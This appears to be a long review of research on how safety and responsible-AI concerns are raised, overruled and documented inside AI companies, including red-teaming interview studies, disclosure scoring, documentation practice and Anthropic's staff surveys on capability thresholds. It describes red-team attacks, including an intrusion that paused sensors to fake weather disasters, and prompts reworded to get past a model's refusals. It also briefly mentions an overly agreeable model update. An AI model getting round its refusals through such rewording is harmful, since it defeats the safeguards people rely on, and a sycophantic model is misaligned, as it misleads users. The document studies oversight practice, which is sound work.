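The main example comes from a contract red teamer who tested weather-prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused sensors linked to the AI system, and produced false reports of weather disasters. The reports had entertaining touches, and the leaders at first thought these might help promote the product on social media. Later they became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. The tester said the leaders wanted the "blue team", the staff who defend the system, to win. He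 also said that the flaw was in the system's architecture and that the defenders could not fix it.

Another contract tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Both testers talked about AI weather systems, so they may have been describing the same project. Ren and colleagues call the people who halted the attacks leaders in one place and clients in another, so it is unclear whether the order came from the tester's own firm or from the company that had hired it.

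If the testers are right, these are clear cases of overruling. But a leader could have a sound reason to stop an attack, such as an interruption to equipment that forecasters needed, and a contractor might not hear it. The study cannot rule this out because it includes only the testers' accounts.

Red teamers often had little power to insist on their findings. On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, although the sizes in their table range from four to 50. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days reading or watching harmful material. One of the two women among the 15 participants said that her managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women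 because they considered women more stable and less likely to quit.

### Searches that find too little

Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational inertia" for red teaming that finds few problems because the organisation discourages a thorough search. One interviewee explained that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from the training method. Developers have usually guarded best against those bugs. On another project, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have blocked it.

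In the first example the testers stayed too close to what they knew, and in the second they had to avoid it. The manager's instruction was sensible if the engineers had fixed the known attacks, but it also meant that the red team would not check whether they had. In both cases, Ren and colleagues rely on interviewees' opinions that the search was poor. They had no independent measure of how many problems the systems contained, so they cannot tell how much the testers missed.

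Their third term, "organisational mediocracy", by which they mean mediocrity, describes an organisation that finds harms and is willing to act but fixes only the worst cases. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single out such a company, while the safest company would sacrifice customer experience.

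Under the same heading, Ren and colleagues describe testers who could look only for assigned keywords. One worked at a social media platform whose AI system wrote comments beneath users' posts. His team of four divided up a list of banned words, and their discussions did not go beyond it. Another, an outside expert testing a government chatbot, wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. These cases do not quite fit the definition of mediocracy, because the organisation limits which harms people look for before anyone finds them. If the chatbot insults a user without using a listed word, nobody on such a team is responsible for reporting it.

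Testers gave vague answers when the researchers asked whom red teaming was meant to protect. One mentioned people who easily believe others, another teenagers whose psychological state the output might affect, and a third only her platform's customers. Few testers used research on actual users to decide what counted as harmful. This makes it harder to argue for a finding, since a manager who asks who would be hurt, and how badly, may not get a specific answer.

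Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One of the contract testers, however, used ChatGPT when he had trouble finding enough convincing misinformation to feed into a system. He had it rewrite each item in many versions. His team adopted the method and, he said, eventually began to lead the exercises in place of the blue team. A tool may therefore improve a small team's standing as well as its output, although this is one person's account of his own success.

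Some cases did not fit the general pattern. A company testing an AI therapy product arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress. Two university researchers said that testers in their position often reported findings directly to regulators, whereas company testers largely avoided doing so. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development and involving users. This would address several of the complaints, but they did not test whether it works.

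### Getting a concern heard

Responsible-AI staff faced similar difficulties before red teams for language models were common. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, in jobs ranging from engineering to law. Eleven of them did responsible-AI work voluntarily, on top of their official duties.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 professionals but interviewed only 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many others declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners at 17 companies through interviews and workshops. All of them had already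 worked on fairness, meaning whether a system treats different groups of people equitably.

Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees worked at organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. One collected screenshots of bad outputs and circulated them among influential colleagues.

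Screenshots give a manager new evidence about the system, whereas the question about ProPublica only gives him a reason to fear exposure. He may delay a launch to avoid bad press without changing his judgment that the product is harmless. The tactic also works better for harms that would make a good headline. A chatbot that encourages fasting would probably qualify, but one that gives slightly worse advice to people with limited English might not.

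Several interviewees also said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems but could not get their managers and that team to communicate, and more senior people made the decisions. People without seniority sometimes succeeded by producing evidence. In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release, and their results led the organisation to create a full-time team.

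Ali and colleagues found that product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff but often did not act on their advice. One obstacle was the launch date. Product managers controlled a project's time and money, and executives set deadlines partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, by which point major changes would delay the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when they saw a product at the design stage.

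Another obstacle was measurement. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that concrete, and without proof that it should change, the company continued as before. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

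Interviewees adapted by changing how they presented their concerns. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. These tactics can help a good finding get considered fairly, but they also mean that two equally serious findings may be treated differently because the person reporting one of them is better connected.

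Deng and colleagues describe a tactic they call piggybacking, which depends less on personal charm. A company had repeatedly rejected fairness checklists from a data scientist's team. A colleague then suggested adding fairness questions to the privacy impact assessment. Every team already had to complete this form before launching a product, so nobody had to persuade them to fill it in. People from elsewhere in the company began asking to work on fairness.

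The data scientist still doubted that this arrangement would last and wanted executives to fund fairness work separately. Everyone who described borrowing a privacy process worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, so smaller firms may have nothing suitable to borrow. Deng and colleagues report no product that changed because of an answer on the form. A compulsory question makes a team write something about fairness, but a busy team can write that the question does not apply.

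Practitioners also translated their concerns into numbers. A product manager rated models' features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those that came with no fairness analysis or explanation of how they worked. The manager explained that engineers "just don't like low scores". Others said that figures from fairness software made it easier to talk to data scientists, but one admitted that the numbers lost much of the nuance. Engineers who can raise a score just by adding an analysis may do so without fixing the problems it reveals.

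### Concerns that nobody raises

People who volunteer for a study of AI ethics have usually raised a concern before. To learn about everyone else, researchers need to interview people who are not interested in the subject, or watch them work. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) did both at one technology organisation in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI is responsible AI). Between April and November 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing three governance team meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions. They also interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists.

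The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached data scientists. Yet responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team was invited to. A data scientist filling in a template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately told the researchers that the project had none.

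Nahar and colleagues suspect that news stories had led people to equate responsible AI with race and gender, so they overlooked risks such as privacy violations on projects that involved neither. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They also could not record meetings or follow private conversations, where people may have been more open. Still, they directly observed silence in meetings, which people could easily leave out of an interview.

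The researchers then tried to get practitioners to consider harms, in an experiment with 29 people, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Some read plain stories about harms from their own system, while others read stories written to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one story, software for scheduling maintenance neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. People who read the more striking stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms and identified five times as many new categories of harm.

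This suggests that many people can think of harms once something catches their interest, but it does not show that they would raise them at work, where speaking up might delay a colleague's launch. A language model had invented the stories, so they gave readers no new evidence about how their own systems behaved. Some of the harms readers listed may be real risks and others very unlikely, so somebody would still have to investigate them.

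Fear can also keep people from raising problems. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said it was risky to be very loud about slowing a product down. Another had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to find problems near a launch and have no protection when he reported them. Women of colour in two of the studies said they had to be especially careful about how they spoke to colleagues. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who said ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. When a director rarely hears about problems, the products may have few of them, or staff may not be reporting them.

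### What each study can show

A researcher needs to know what a decision-maker believed before seeing new evidence, and why that belief changed, to show that the evidence changed their judgment. The researcher must at least establish that a finding reached someone before claiming that the person overruled it. A concern that nobody raised may leave no trace, so the best evidence of it comes from observing meetings or asking people what they kept to themselves.

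| Study | Judgment changed by evidence | Judgment overruled | Concern never raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Some evidence: volunteers' results led to new teams | Yes, from the staff's side | Indirect: some called the subject taboo |
| Ali and colleagues | Very little | Yes, mainly from ethics staff | Partial: staff described the risks of speaking up |
| Deng and colleagues | Better understanding among colleagues, but no changed launch | One clear case, the rejected checklists | Very little, since all participants worked on fairness |
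| Ren and colleagues | Very little | Yes, from the testers' side | Indirect: narrow assignments |
| Nahar and colleagues | No: the experiment used invented stories | Very little | Yes, in the meetings they observed |

The studies contain many accounts of practitioners being overruled and few of practitioners persuading others. This may reflect what usually happens, but interviewers also asked about barriers and challenges, and testers have much less to say about a problem that their manager quickly accepted and fixed.

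### What has changed since 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, found that responsible-AI work had become more formal. Earlier studies mostly described individual advocates who improvised. Since 2023, more studies have described specialised jobs, regular fairness tests, internal audits and committees that review products.

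In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. This study is particularly useful because most of the other evidence for change compares different people at different companies, so some of the difference could come from whom the researchers recruited. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people and question them as they work.

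More formal procedures have not removed the earlier obstacles. The review also found that organisational support remained uneven and staff often lacked training for the work. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had the templates and specialised staff that earlier advocates had wanted, but its data scientists largely ignored them. Testing was part of the red teamers' job in Ren and colleagues' study, but leaders could still call off an attack. Recent studies therefore confirm the earlier accounts of weak authority but revise the explanation, because they show that a company can fail to act on a concern even when it has a process for raising it.

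*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which draws on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management, gives a more favourable picture of managers. Product managers saw themselves as guardrails rather than gatekeepers in ethical decisions about generative AI. Some organised team reviews or set data privacy standards even though their employers gave them no explicit incentive. The study concludes that such efforts are worthwhile but not enough to make responsible AI work at scale. If product managers do not consider themselves gatekeepers, a tester may struggle to find out who can stop a launch.

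### Why managers have to choose

The director who denied having ethical problems was more convincing when he told Ali and colleagues that a small team could not keep auditing all of his company's products. Each product team had its own standards, and the company reviewed launches. Ethics staff can reasonably doubt those reviews, but they cannot inspect everything themselves.

Suppose a company receives 200 reports of possible harm before a launch, and ten of them are serious. Two engineers have ten working days and can each investigate two reports a day, so they can cover 40. If they choose at random, they will find two of the serious problems on average. If a manager first skims all 200 and picks 40 that include eight of the serious ones, the engineers will find eight.

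That is a good result, but 160 reports remain unexamined and two of them are serious. Any of the people who wrote those 160 could truthfully tell an interviewer that the company had ignored a warning, though in 158 cases the company would have lost little by ignoring it. If the manager had picked only three of the serious reports, perhaps because the rest described unfamiliar harms, the interviews would sound much the same. Researchers therefore cannot tell from accounts of ignored warnings whether a manager chose well.

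The manager would also find it hard to tell a good selection of reports from a mediocre one. If the engineers spot-checked ten of the unexamined reports at each launch, they would find one of the two missed problems only about once in eight launches.

Managers also have to weigh risks against one another. Postponing the gym chatbot to prevent advice on fasting might delay a fix for a leak of members' health data. Some of the responses that frustrate ethics staff are requests for a way to decide. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85%. He often had no clear answer, and the law didn't provide one.

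None of this justifies every refusal. A manager whose promotion depends on launching has a reason to see findings as weak, and the people who bear the harm rarely take part in the decision. As a check on such decisions, several groups at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference recommended letting people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, stop a project without being overruled.

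Letting any one person veto a launch would protect a lone tester who is right, but it would also let anyone who is mistaken block one. If 50 people each had a 2% chance of wrongly blocking a given launch, and they decided independently, at least one would block it about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). Companies could reduce that problem by letting anyone pause a launch until a committee has looked at the evidence. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with a related system, which they mostly liked. An assessment early in development identifies sensitive products, and a committee must approve them. Early review also gives a manager cheaper options than cancelling a launch, but whether it leads to better decisions depends on what the committee does when a finding is serious and the fix is expensive.

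## What is written down and what is left out

People who check a launch decision months later have to rely largely on documents, because staff change jobs and those who stay tend to remember a decision in light of how it turned out. The tester with 500 prompts could have left four kinds of record.

The result is the attack success rate of 1.8%. The method is how she got that figure, including where the prompts came from and the choice to count a half-refusal as a refusal. The reasoning is why the people at the approval meeting considered 1.8% good enough for this release. The dissent is anything someone knew or believed that counted against approval, such as the reworded prompt that the model answered in full.

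A later reader who has only the result can compare two models, but has to trust that the company tested both in the same way. A record of the method lets the reader repeat the test. A record of the reasoning helps the reader judge whether a decision still applies when circumstances change. For example, if managers accepted 1.8% because only 200 employees would use the model, their approval should not carry over to a public launch. A record of dissent lets the company find out afterwards whether the objector was right.

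### What developers publish about social impact

Results and methods are the easiest records to study from outside because developers publish some of them when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models not yet adapted to a particular use. A report could include several documents, such as a technical paper, a blog post and a system card, which describes a model and the tests run on it.

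They also collected 248 sources that appeared after release. Of these, 211 were independent, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 were by developers who tested their own models alongside other companies'. Even so, in the abstract they call all 248 third-party sources.

The researchers scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects. A source scored 0 if it reported no evaluation and 1 if it made only a vague remark, such as that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result but too little detail about the method, and 3 if a reader could understand or repeat the evaluation. For environmental impact and financial cost, technical details that would allow a rough estimate were enough for a 1. When two people scored the same item independently, they gave the same score 85% of the time.

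Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64 in the revised version, up from 0.72 and 2.62 in the first. For each subject, the table gives the number of release reports with no evaluation of it and the number of outside evaluations the researchers found. A source that tested several models counts once for each model.

| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation (of 186) | Outside evaluations |
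|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 (65%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 109 (59%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 100 (54%) | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 171 (92%) | 0 |

The two averages are not quite comparable. Reuel and colleagues scored every release report on all seven subjects, so each omission lowered the developers' average. They found outside evaluations by searching for particular subjects, so a paper about carbon emissions did not get a zero for omitting privacy. Of the 1,302 scores for release reports (186 × 7), 873 were zeros for omitted subjects. The averages reported for each type of developer imply that the other 429 scores averaged about 1.7. Outside evaluations were still more detailed,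 but about half of the gap comes from subjects that developers left out.

Including the omissions makes sense for measuring what a customer can learn from a release report. Outsiders can fill some gaps by testing a model for bias themselves, but they cannot find out how many people labelled the training data or what the developer paid them, which explains the zero in the last row. Outside sources usually scored only 1 on financial costs, where they also depend on the developer's figures.

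Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting had declined, most clearly on environmental impact. In the first version of the study, the average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models from the same quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less steady, with an average of 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, which was higher than in most earlier quarters.

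Averages can also change because different developers release models in different quarters, so comparisons within one company are more informative. Meta scored 3 on bias for each of its first three releases in the study, but no more than 1 for any of the next four. It still scored 3 on environmental impact for Llama 4 in April 2025, so even a large developer could still report that impact in detail.

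The scale measures detail, so a developer could score 3 for a thorough account of a poor test. It also covers only the first two kinds of record, so a developer could score 3 on every subject without explaining why the results justified a release or mentioning that anyone had objected. The study excludes fields such as biosecurity, and for this reason the researchers left out reports they had looked at from specialist evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR. The study therefore does not show how well developers document tests of whether models help with weapons.

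### Why a subject is missing

To find out why developers leave subjects out, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, for about half an hour each. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two in academia and one at a civil society organisation. All had conducted or developed evaluations, but not all worked for a model developer.

An employee who worked on model design at a for-profit company said that bias received reasonable consideration but was not a priority, and that given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Someone who developed evaluations at another company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies did not want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything".

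A university researcher gave a technical explanation for the gaps on bias, saying that some stereotypes depend so much on context that no suitable tests exist for them. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on privacy and labour largely to a lack of reliable methods, but the decline in environmental reporting to changed priorities, since developers had reported environmental impacts before. Their explanation for the environmental decline is convincing, and Meta's continued reporting supports it. Their explanation for the labour gaps is weaker, because developers can report what they pay their moderators without a new method.

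Fear for its reputation can also lead a company to test. The same university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because they understand how it could embarrass them. A company can fix toxic output and advertise the improvement, whereas publishing an emissions figure may only bring criticism. The employee who spoke about downplaying bias said more generally that companies run these evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product or affects business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

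These interviews are good evidence that such motives exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and showed participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations, so some people may have been explaining a decline they had not noticed themselves. The speaker who mentioned downplaying bias was describing their own side, but the remark about the environment was a generalisation about companies.

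The interviewers also had questions to ask about evaluations that a developer had run but not published, including who decides what to release and whether legal or public relations concerns play a part. They could skip any that did not apply, and the study does not report how many people said their employer held results back. A zero could therefore mean that the developer never ran a test or that it ran one and kept the result private.

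Some results also appear late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model, when many customers had already chosen it. Developers could reduce uncertainty by stating which tests they had not run. Reuel and colleagues planned to score such a statement as 0, but never found one.

### What teams keep for themselves

A company can keep good internal records without publishing them. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 product practitioners, and only six described documenting and sharing their evaluation methods. The other 13 may have kept notes without mentioning them, since documentation was one of many topics in the interviews.

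The researchers describe what four of the six kept:

- One team wrote "metrics cards" that gave each measure the same definition across the company's products.
- A marketing specialist built a set of reference answers, with guidelines for rating a system against them.
- A designer of voice systems for vehicles wrote up a way of collecting user feedback as a blueprint for other teams.
- The developer of an educational platform kept a document of linked prompts, in which he tried to turn his own reactions into criteria that he could update later.

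All four record how evaluations are done. A colleague can use them to run another evaluation, but they do not explain why anyone accepted the earlier results.

The participant whose team wrote the metrics cards came closest to recording reasons. She wanted a portfolio of decisions explaining why the team had chosen particular measures, so that nobody would have to work them out again, but she said people were not used to documenting things. Her team had also never decided what groundedness score would require action, and a record of why it chose that measure would not have settled what the score should be.

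Dissent is harder to find in these studies. A data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that when he reports a problem late in development, his coworkers say they will launch anyway and deal with it later. He said the team is then left with known faults that nobody will pay to fix. If nobody writes down who raised a fault and who chose to launch, a later team may think the earlier one missed it.

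OpenAI's account of the update that made its model overly agreeable is a rare public record of internal doubts, but the company published it only after withdrawing the update. Neither van der Maden and colleagues nor Reuel and colleagues counted recorded objections, so companies may record more objections than outsiders can see.

### When people fill in the form

Before chatbots became popular, researchers were studying how practitioners document their work. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied 14 people on four teams at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. They interviewed each person, asked them to fill in a form about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them again.

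The form contained all 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a well-known template. Some were about basic facts, such as who had created the dataset. Others were about whether people had consented to the collection of their data, or whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for.

Participants normally kept information about datasets wherever was convenient, such as in wikis, slides, newsletters and emails. Several considered the program that produced a dataset its best documentation, and one called the code "the source of truth". Code still shows what the computer does when a written description has become outdated, but it rarely shows why someone wrote it that way. For example, the data scientist in Passi and Jackson's study deleted the loan applicants who were hardest to classify. His code would have shown that he removed them, but not that he had first tried to keep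 them.

The form did not make participants think much about harm. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for use than about whether anyone should use it, and they did not connect the form's questions with responsible AI. They were unsure how much detail to give, and typically did not ask for help when they could not answer a question.

Heger and colleagues caution that they were not evaluating the template. Its creators recommend adapting the questions to the project, but participants received the whole list in a 15-page document. The study also examined how people document data, rather than how they make decisions about safety. Still, it shows that a person can answer questions about harm routinely, so a completed form is weak evidence that anyone considered the problem.

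One team had started writing its own datasheets after building a model on data whose origin nobody had recorded. A member said the data was very useful but had become useless without that information. A datasheet can also help its readers even if its author gains little from writing it. Heger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Boyd, who asked data scientists and engineers to think aloud about a dataset. Those who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than those who did not.

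Participants wanted software to fill in as much of the form as possible. Heger and colleagues point out that this would defeat the aim of making people reflect. A sensible compromise for a safety test would be for software to record the model version, settings, date and scores, and for the people who made the decision to write down the reasons and objections, which software cannot recover from a test log.

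### Reasons for leaving things out, and what a rule could change

For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners about documents such as model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and performance. Twelve worked at AI platform companies, eight at big technology firms and four at consultancies. All were already developing or using such documents, so the interviews probably missed some of the reasons other people ignore documentation altogether. The researchers' employer, the Partnership on AI, runs a project to standardise these documents.

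Lack of time was a common complaint. A startup founder called documentation a luxury, and engineers said it did not count towards promotion. The problem goes beyond these 24 people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations in which documentation was among the biggest challenges of building and deploying machine-learning systems. Long forms add to the time pressure, since the 51 questions in Heger and colleagues' exercise would take eight and a half hours at ten minutes each.

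Some of Chang and Custis's participants had made the document a condition of launch. Such a rule can help because a manager who wants to launch has to give someone time to write it. But people can still fill in the document afterwards, as did one team that Nahar and colleagues observed. Some of Chang and Custis's participants kept rough notes as they worked and tidied them up at the end of each stage. A company could require dated notes like these, which would be quicker to write and harder to adjust once the outcome was known.

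Other teams did not know what to write. Nine of the 24 participants used public templates, and one team cut a template down because it had too many questions. A rule can easily provide a shorter form with a line for unresolved objections, but it cannot make every question answerable. Several participants struggled to predict how people might misuse their models, and one said "we don't know what we don't know". A form that accepts "we have not tested this" as an answer would at least discourage people from inventing a reassuring one.

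Some practitioners could not imagine who would read their documentation. One participant worried that a complete account would become a wall of text that nobody read, while a short one would not properly cover the model's limitations. Some consultants' clients preferred phoning technical support to reading the documentation, and others told the consultants not to prioritise it. At one large company, by contrast, people discussed documents in meetings, and an employee said that expecting follow-up questions made authors write more carefully. A rule could provide such readers by requiring a named reviewer to respond to each document and allowing them to send it back, though this would probably achieve little if the reviewer received 200 documents a week and approved them all.

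Legal and reputational risks give companies a reason to leave out things they know. Chang and Custis found organisations reluctant to reveal how their models worked, and fear of bad publicity came up as another reason in interviews by Reuel and colleagues. A documentation rule could change this incentive more than a single company can. If only one of ten developers publishes its emissions, journalists can criticise only that developer, but if all ten have to publish, the one with the lowest emissions can advertise that fact.

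If a disclosure rule requires developers to publish every test they run but lets them choose which tests to run, a company that expects a bad result can avoid publishing it by not testing. A better rule would list the subjects every developer must cover and require developers to state explicitly which ones they have not tested. Reuel and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure together with legal protection for developers that report problems in good faith. They also warn that exposing gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that new requirements could burden small developers more than large ones.

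Mandatory publication could make internal records less candid. A tester who expects her objection to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit may soften it or mention it only in conversation. A rule could require a full internal record, available to an auditor, and a shorter public one. Readers of the public record would still have to trust whoever decided what to remove, as they already do with some reports on severe risks that developers publish with redactions.

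Some knowledge is hard to put into words, and a rule can change this obstacle least, although people sometimes blame it when they simply haven't written something down. A participant who led documentation work at a large firm imagined practitioners asking why they should write down something that was already in their heads. Another described a colleague who had left and was the only person who understood a model. Much of that knowledge could probably have been written down, and a rule might have preserved it. By contrast, a tester who senses that a reply is slightly wrong may be unable to explain why, however long the form is. She can still attach the reply, mark the sentence that bothered her and say how confident she is. Another tester can then look at the same sentence and may be able to say what is wrong with it.

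### Turning a bare entry into a record

Suppose the company that tested its model with 500 prompts has an approval form with a box for safety, and the product manager writes "no significant concerns". He may be sincere, since the score was below the limit and he may have judged the tester's extra prompt too unusual to matter. But a reader of the form cannot tell whether nobody had a concern or somebody had one and he decided it was not significant.

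A fuller entry for the same decision might look like this:

| Kind of record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Nine of 500 prompts succeeded (1.8%). The limit is below 2%. One half-refusal counts as a refusal. If it counted as a success, the rate would be 2.0% and the model would fail. |
| Method | We sent single messages in English from a public list. One tester graded the replies and consulted a colleague about the half-refusal. We did not test long conversations or other languages. |
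| Dissent | The tester reworded the prompt behind the half-refusal and got a full answer. She then reworded 20 prompts that the model had refused, and four worked. She recommends waiting a week for a fix. |
| Reasoning | The product manager approves a four-week trial with 200 employees, but not a public launch. He accepts that rewording is a real weakness. He expects few employees to try it, and two reviewers will read flagged conversations every day. |
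| Review | The trial stops if any employee obtains dangerous instructions. Before a public launch, the team will fix the weakness and test 500 new prompts, half of them reworded. |

The entry is less than a page long and mostly contains things people at the company already knew. Writing it down also makes the narrow pass harder to overlook. If the 500 prompts were a random sample of similar requests, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 3.4%. The test therefore could not show whether the true rate was below the limit, even without the dispute over the half-refusal.

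Four weeks later, a new product manager who wants to launch the model publicly can see that her predecessor approved only a small trial with daily checks. The company can also compare his expectation with what happened, which would have been impossible with the bare entry because it didn't include his expectation. If the reviewers find that 30 of the 200 employees tried rewording a refused request, he underestimated how often this would happen, and the tester's warning deserves more weight next time.

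The fuller entry still depends on the manager's honesty. He may have approved the trial because he had promised his director a date, and only afterwards come up with the argument about employees. He could also be mistaken about his own reasons. But before the trial starts, the tester can read what he wrote and point out that employees often test the limits of a new chatbot for fun.

A company probably does not need this much detail for every update. It could require a full entry when a result falls close to a limit, when someone changes a grading rule during the test, or when anyone involved objects to the decision. This release meets all three conditions. The tester should be able to require a full entry herself, because a manager who sees no significant concerns has no reason to ask for one.

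## What is known from inside frontier AI companies

Frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers have published very little direct observation of how safety staff at these companies work. Forsythe, Passi, and Nahar and colleagues watched practitioners at work, but none followed a frontier company's safety team through a decision to release a model.

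Outsiders therefore rely on substitutes. A few employees give interviews, Anthropic has published staff survey results, and some companies have let outside assessors read internal documents or work in their offices.

### Who agrees to talk

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners, but only three took part. Only one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed worked at an AI company. Researchers who depend on volunteers hear mainly from people who have permission to speak or have already left their companies.

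Company staff are easier to reach when the questions are about the future of the field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI systems will take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left one. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so about one in seven accepted, and they found ten of the 25 through professional connections or other participants' suggestions.

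Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty, not necessarily the same people, gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do such research. Half of this second group expected companies to keep the models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Participants mentioned the wish to protect a competitive lead (12 interviews) and a shortage of computing power (ten) as reasons to keep the models internal. In ten interviews, participants thought the need for revenue and investors would push companies towards public release.

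These are forecasts of what companies will do, not accounts of releases that participants had worked on. Field and colleagues list all 11 current and former company staff as research scientists, a job title that does not show whether any of them had reviewed a model before launch. The study also used Claude, one of Anthropic's own models, to sort participants' positions into the categories used for the figures on release. Academics in the study were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. People with different expectations may read the same test result differently, so a university researcher's reaction is an uncertain guide to a company researcher's.

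*Under the Radar?* (2024), an older study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, dealt more directly with testing. It drew on interviews with 16 experts on the evaluation of general-purpose models, including four employees of companies that developed generative AI. One company employee felt that growing pressure to release models quickly made it harder to push back and take evaluation seriously. This is direct testimony about deadlines, but it comes from one person and predates most of the outside review that companies now accept.

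In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the wider AI safety community through its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce a shared set of moral convictions and claims about AI, and that members have carried these ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The study helps explain which dangers a safety team might think of first, but it cannot show what the team does when a test for one of them gives an unclear result.

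### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic has published some evidence of how its own staff judge a model. Its safety policy included a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. By early 2026, its models were scoring so well on the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached this threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company said that it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to make the decision. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. None thought so, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

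Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had such a replacement, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. This suggests that the earlier count of zero out of 16 was taken after such discussions.

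Following up with respondents is sensible when a question is easy to misread, but a company that follows up only with people who gave the alarming answer can correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose four of 16 employees say yes, 12 say no, and two people in each group misunderstood the question. A follow-up with only the four reduces the number of yes answers to two. A follow-up with all 16 also finds the two who should have said yes, so the total stays at four.

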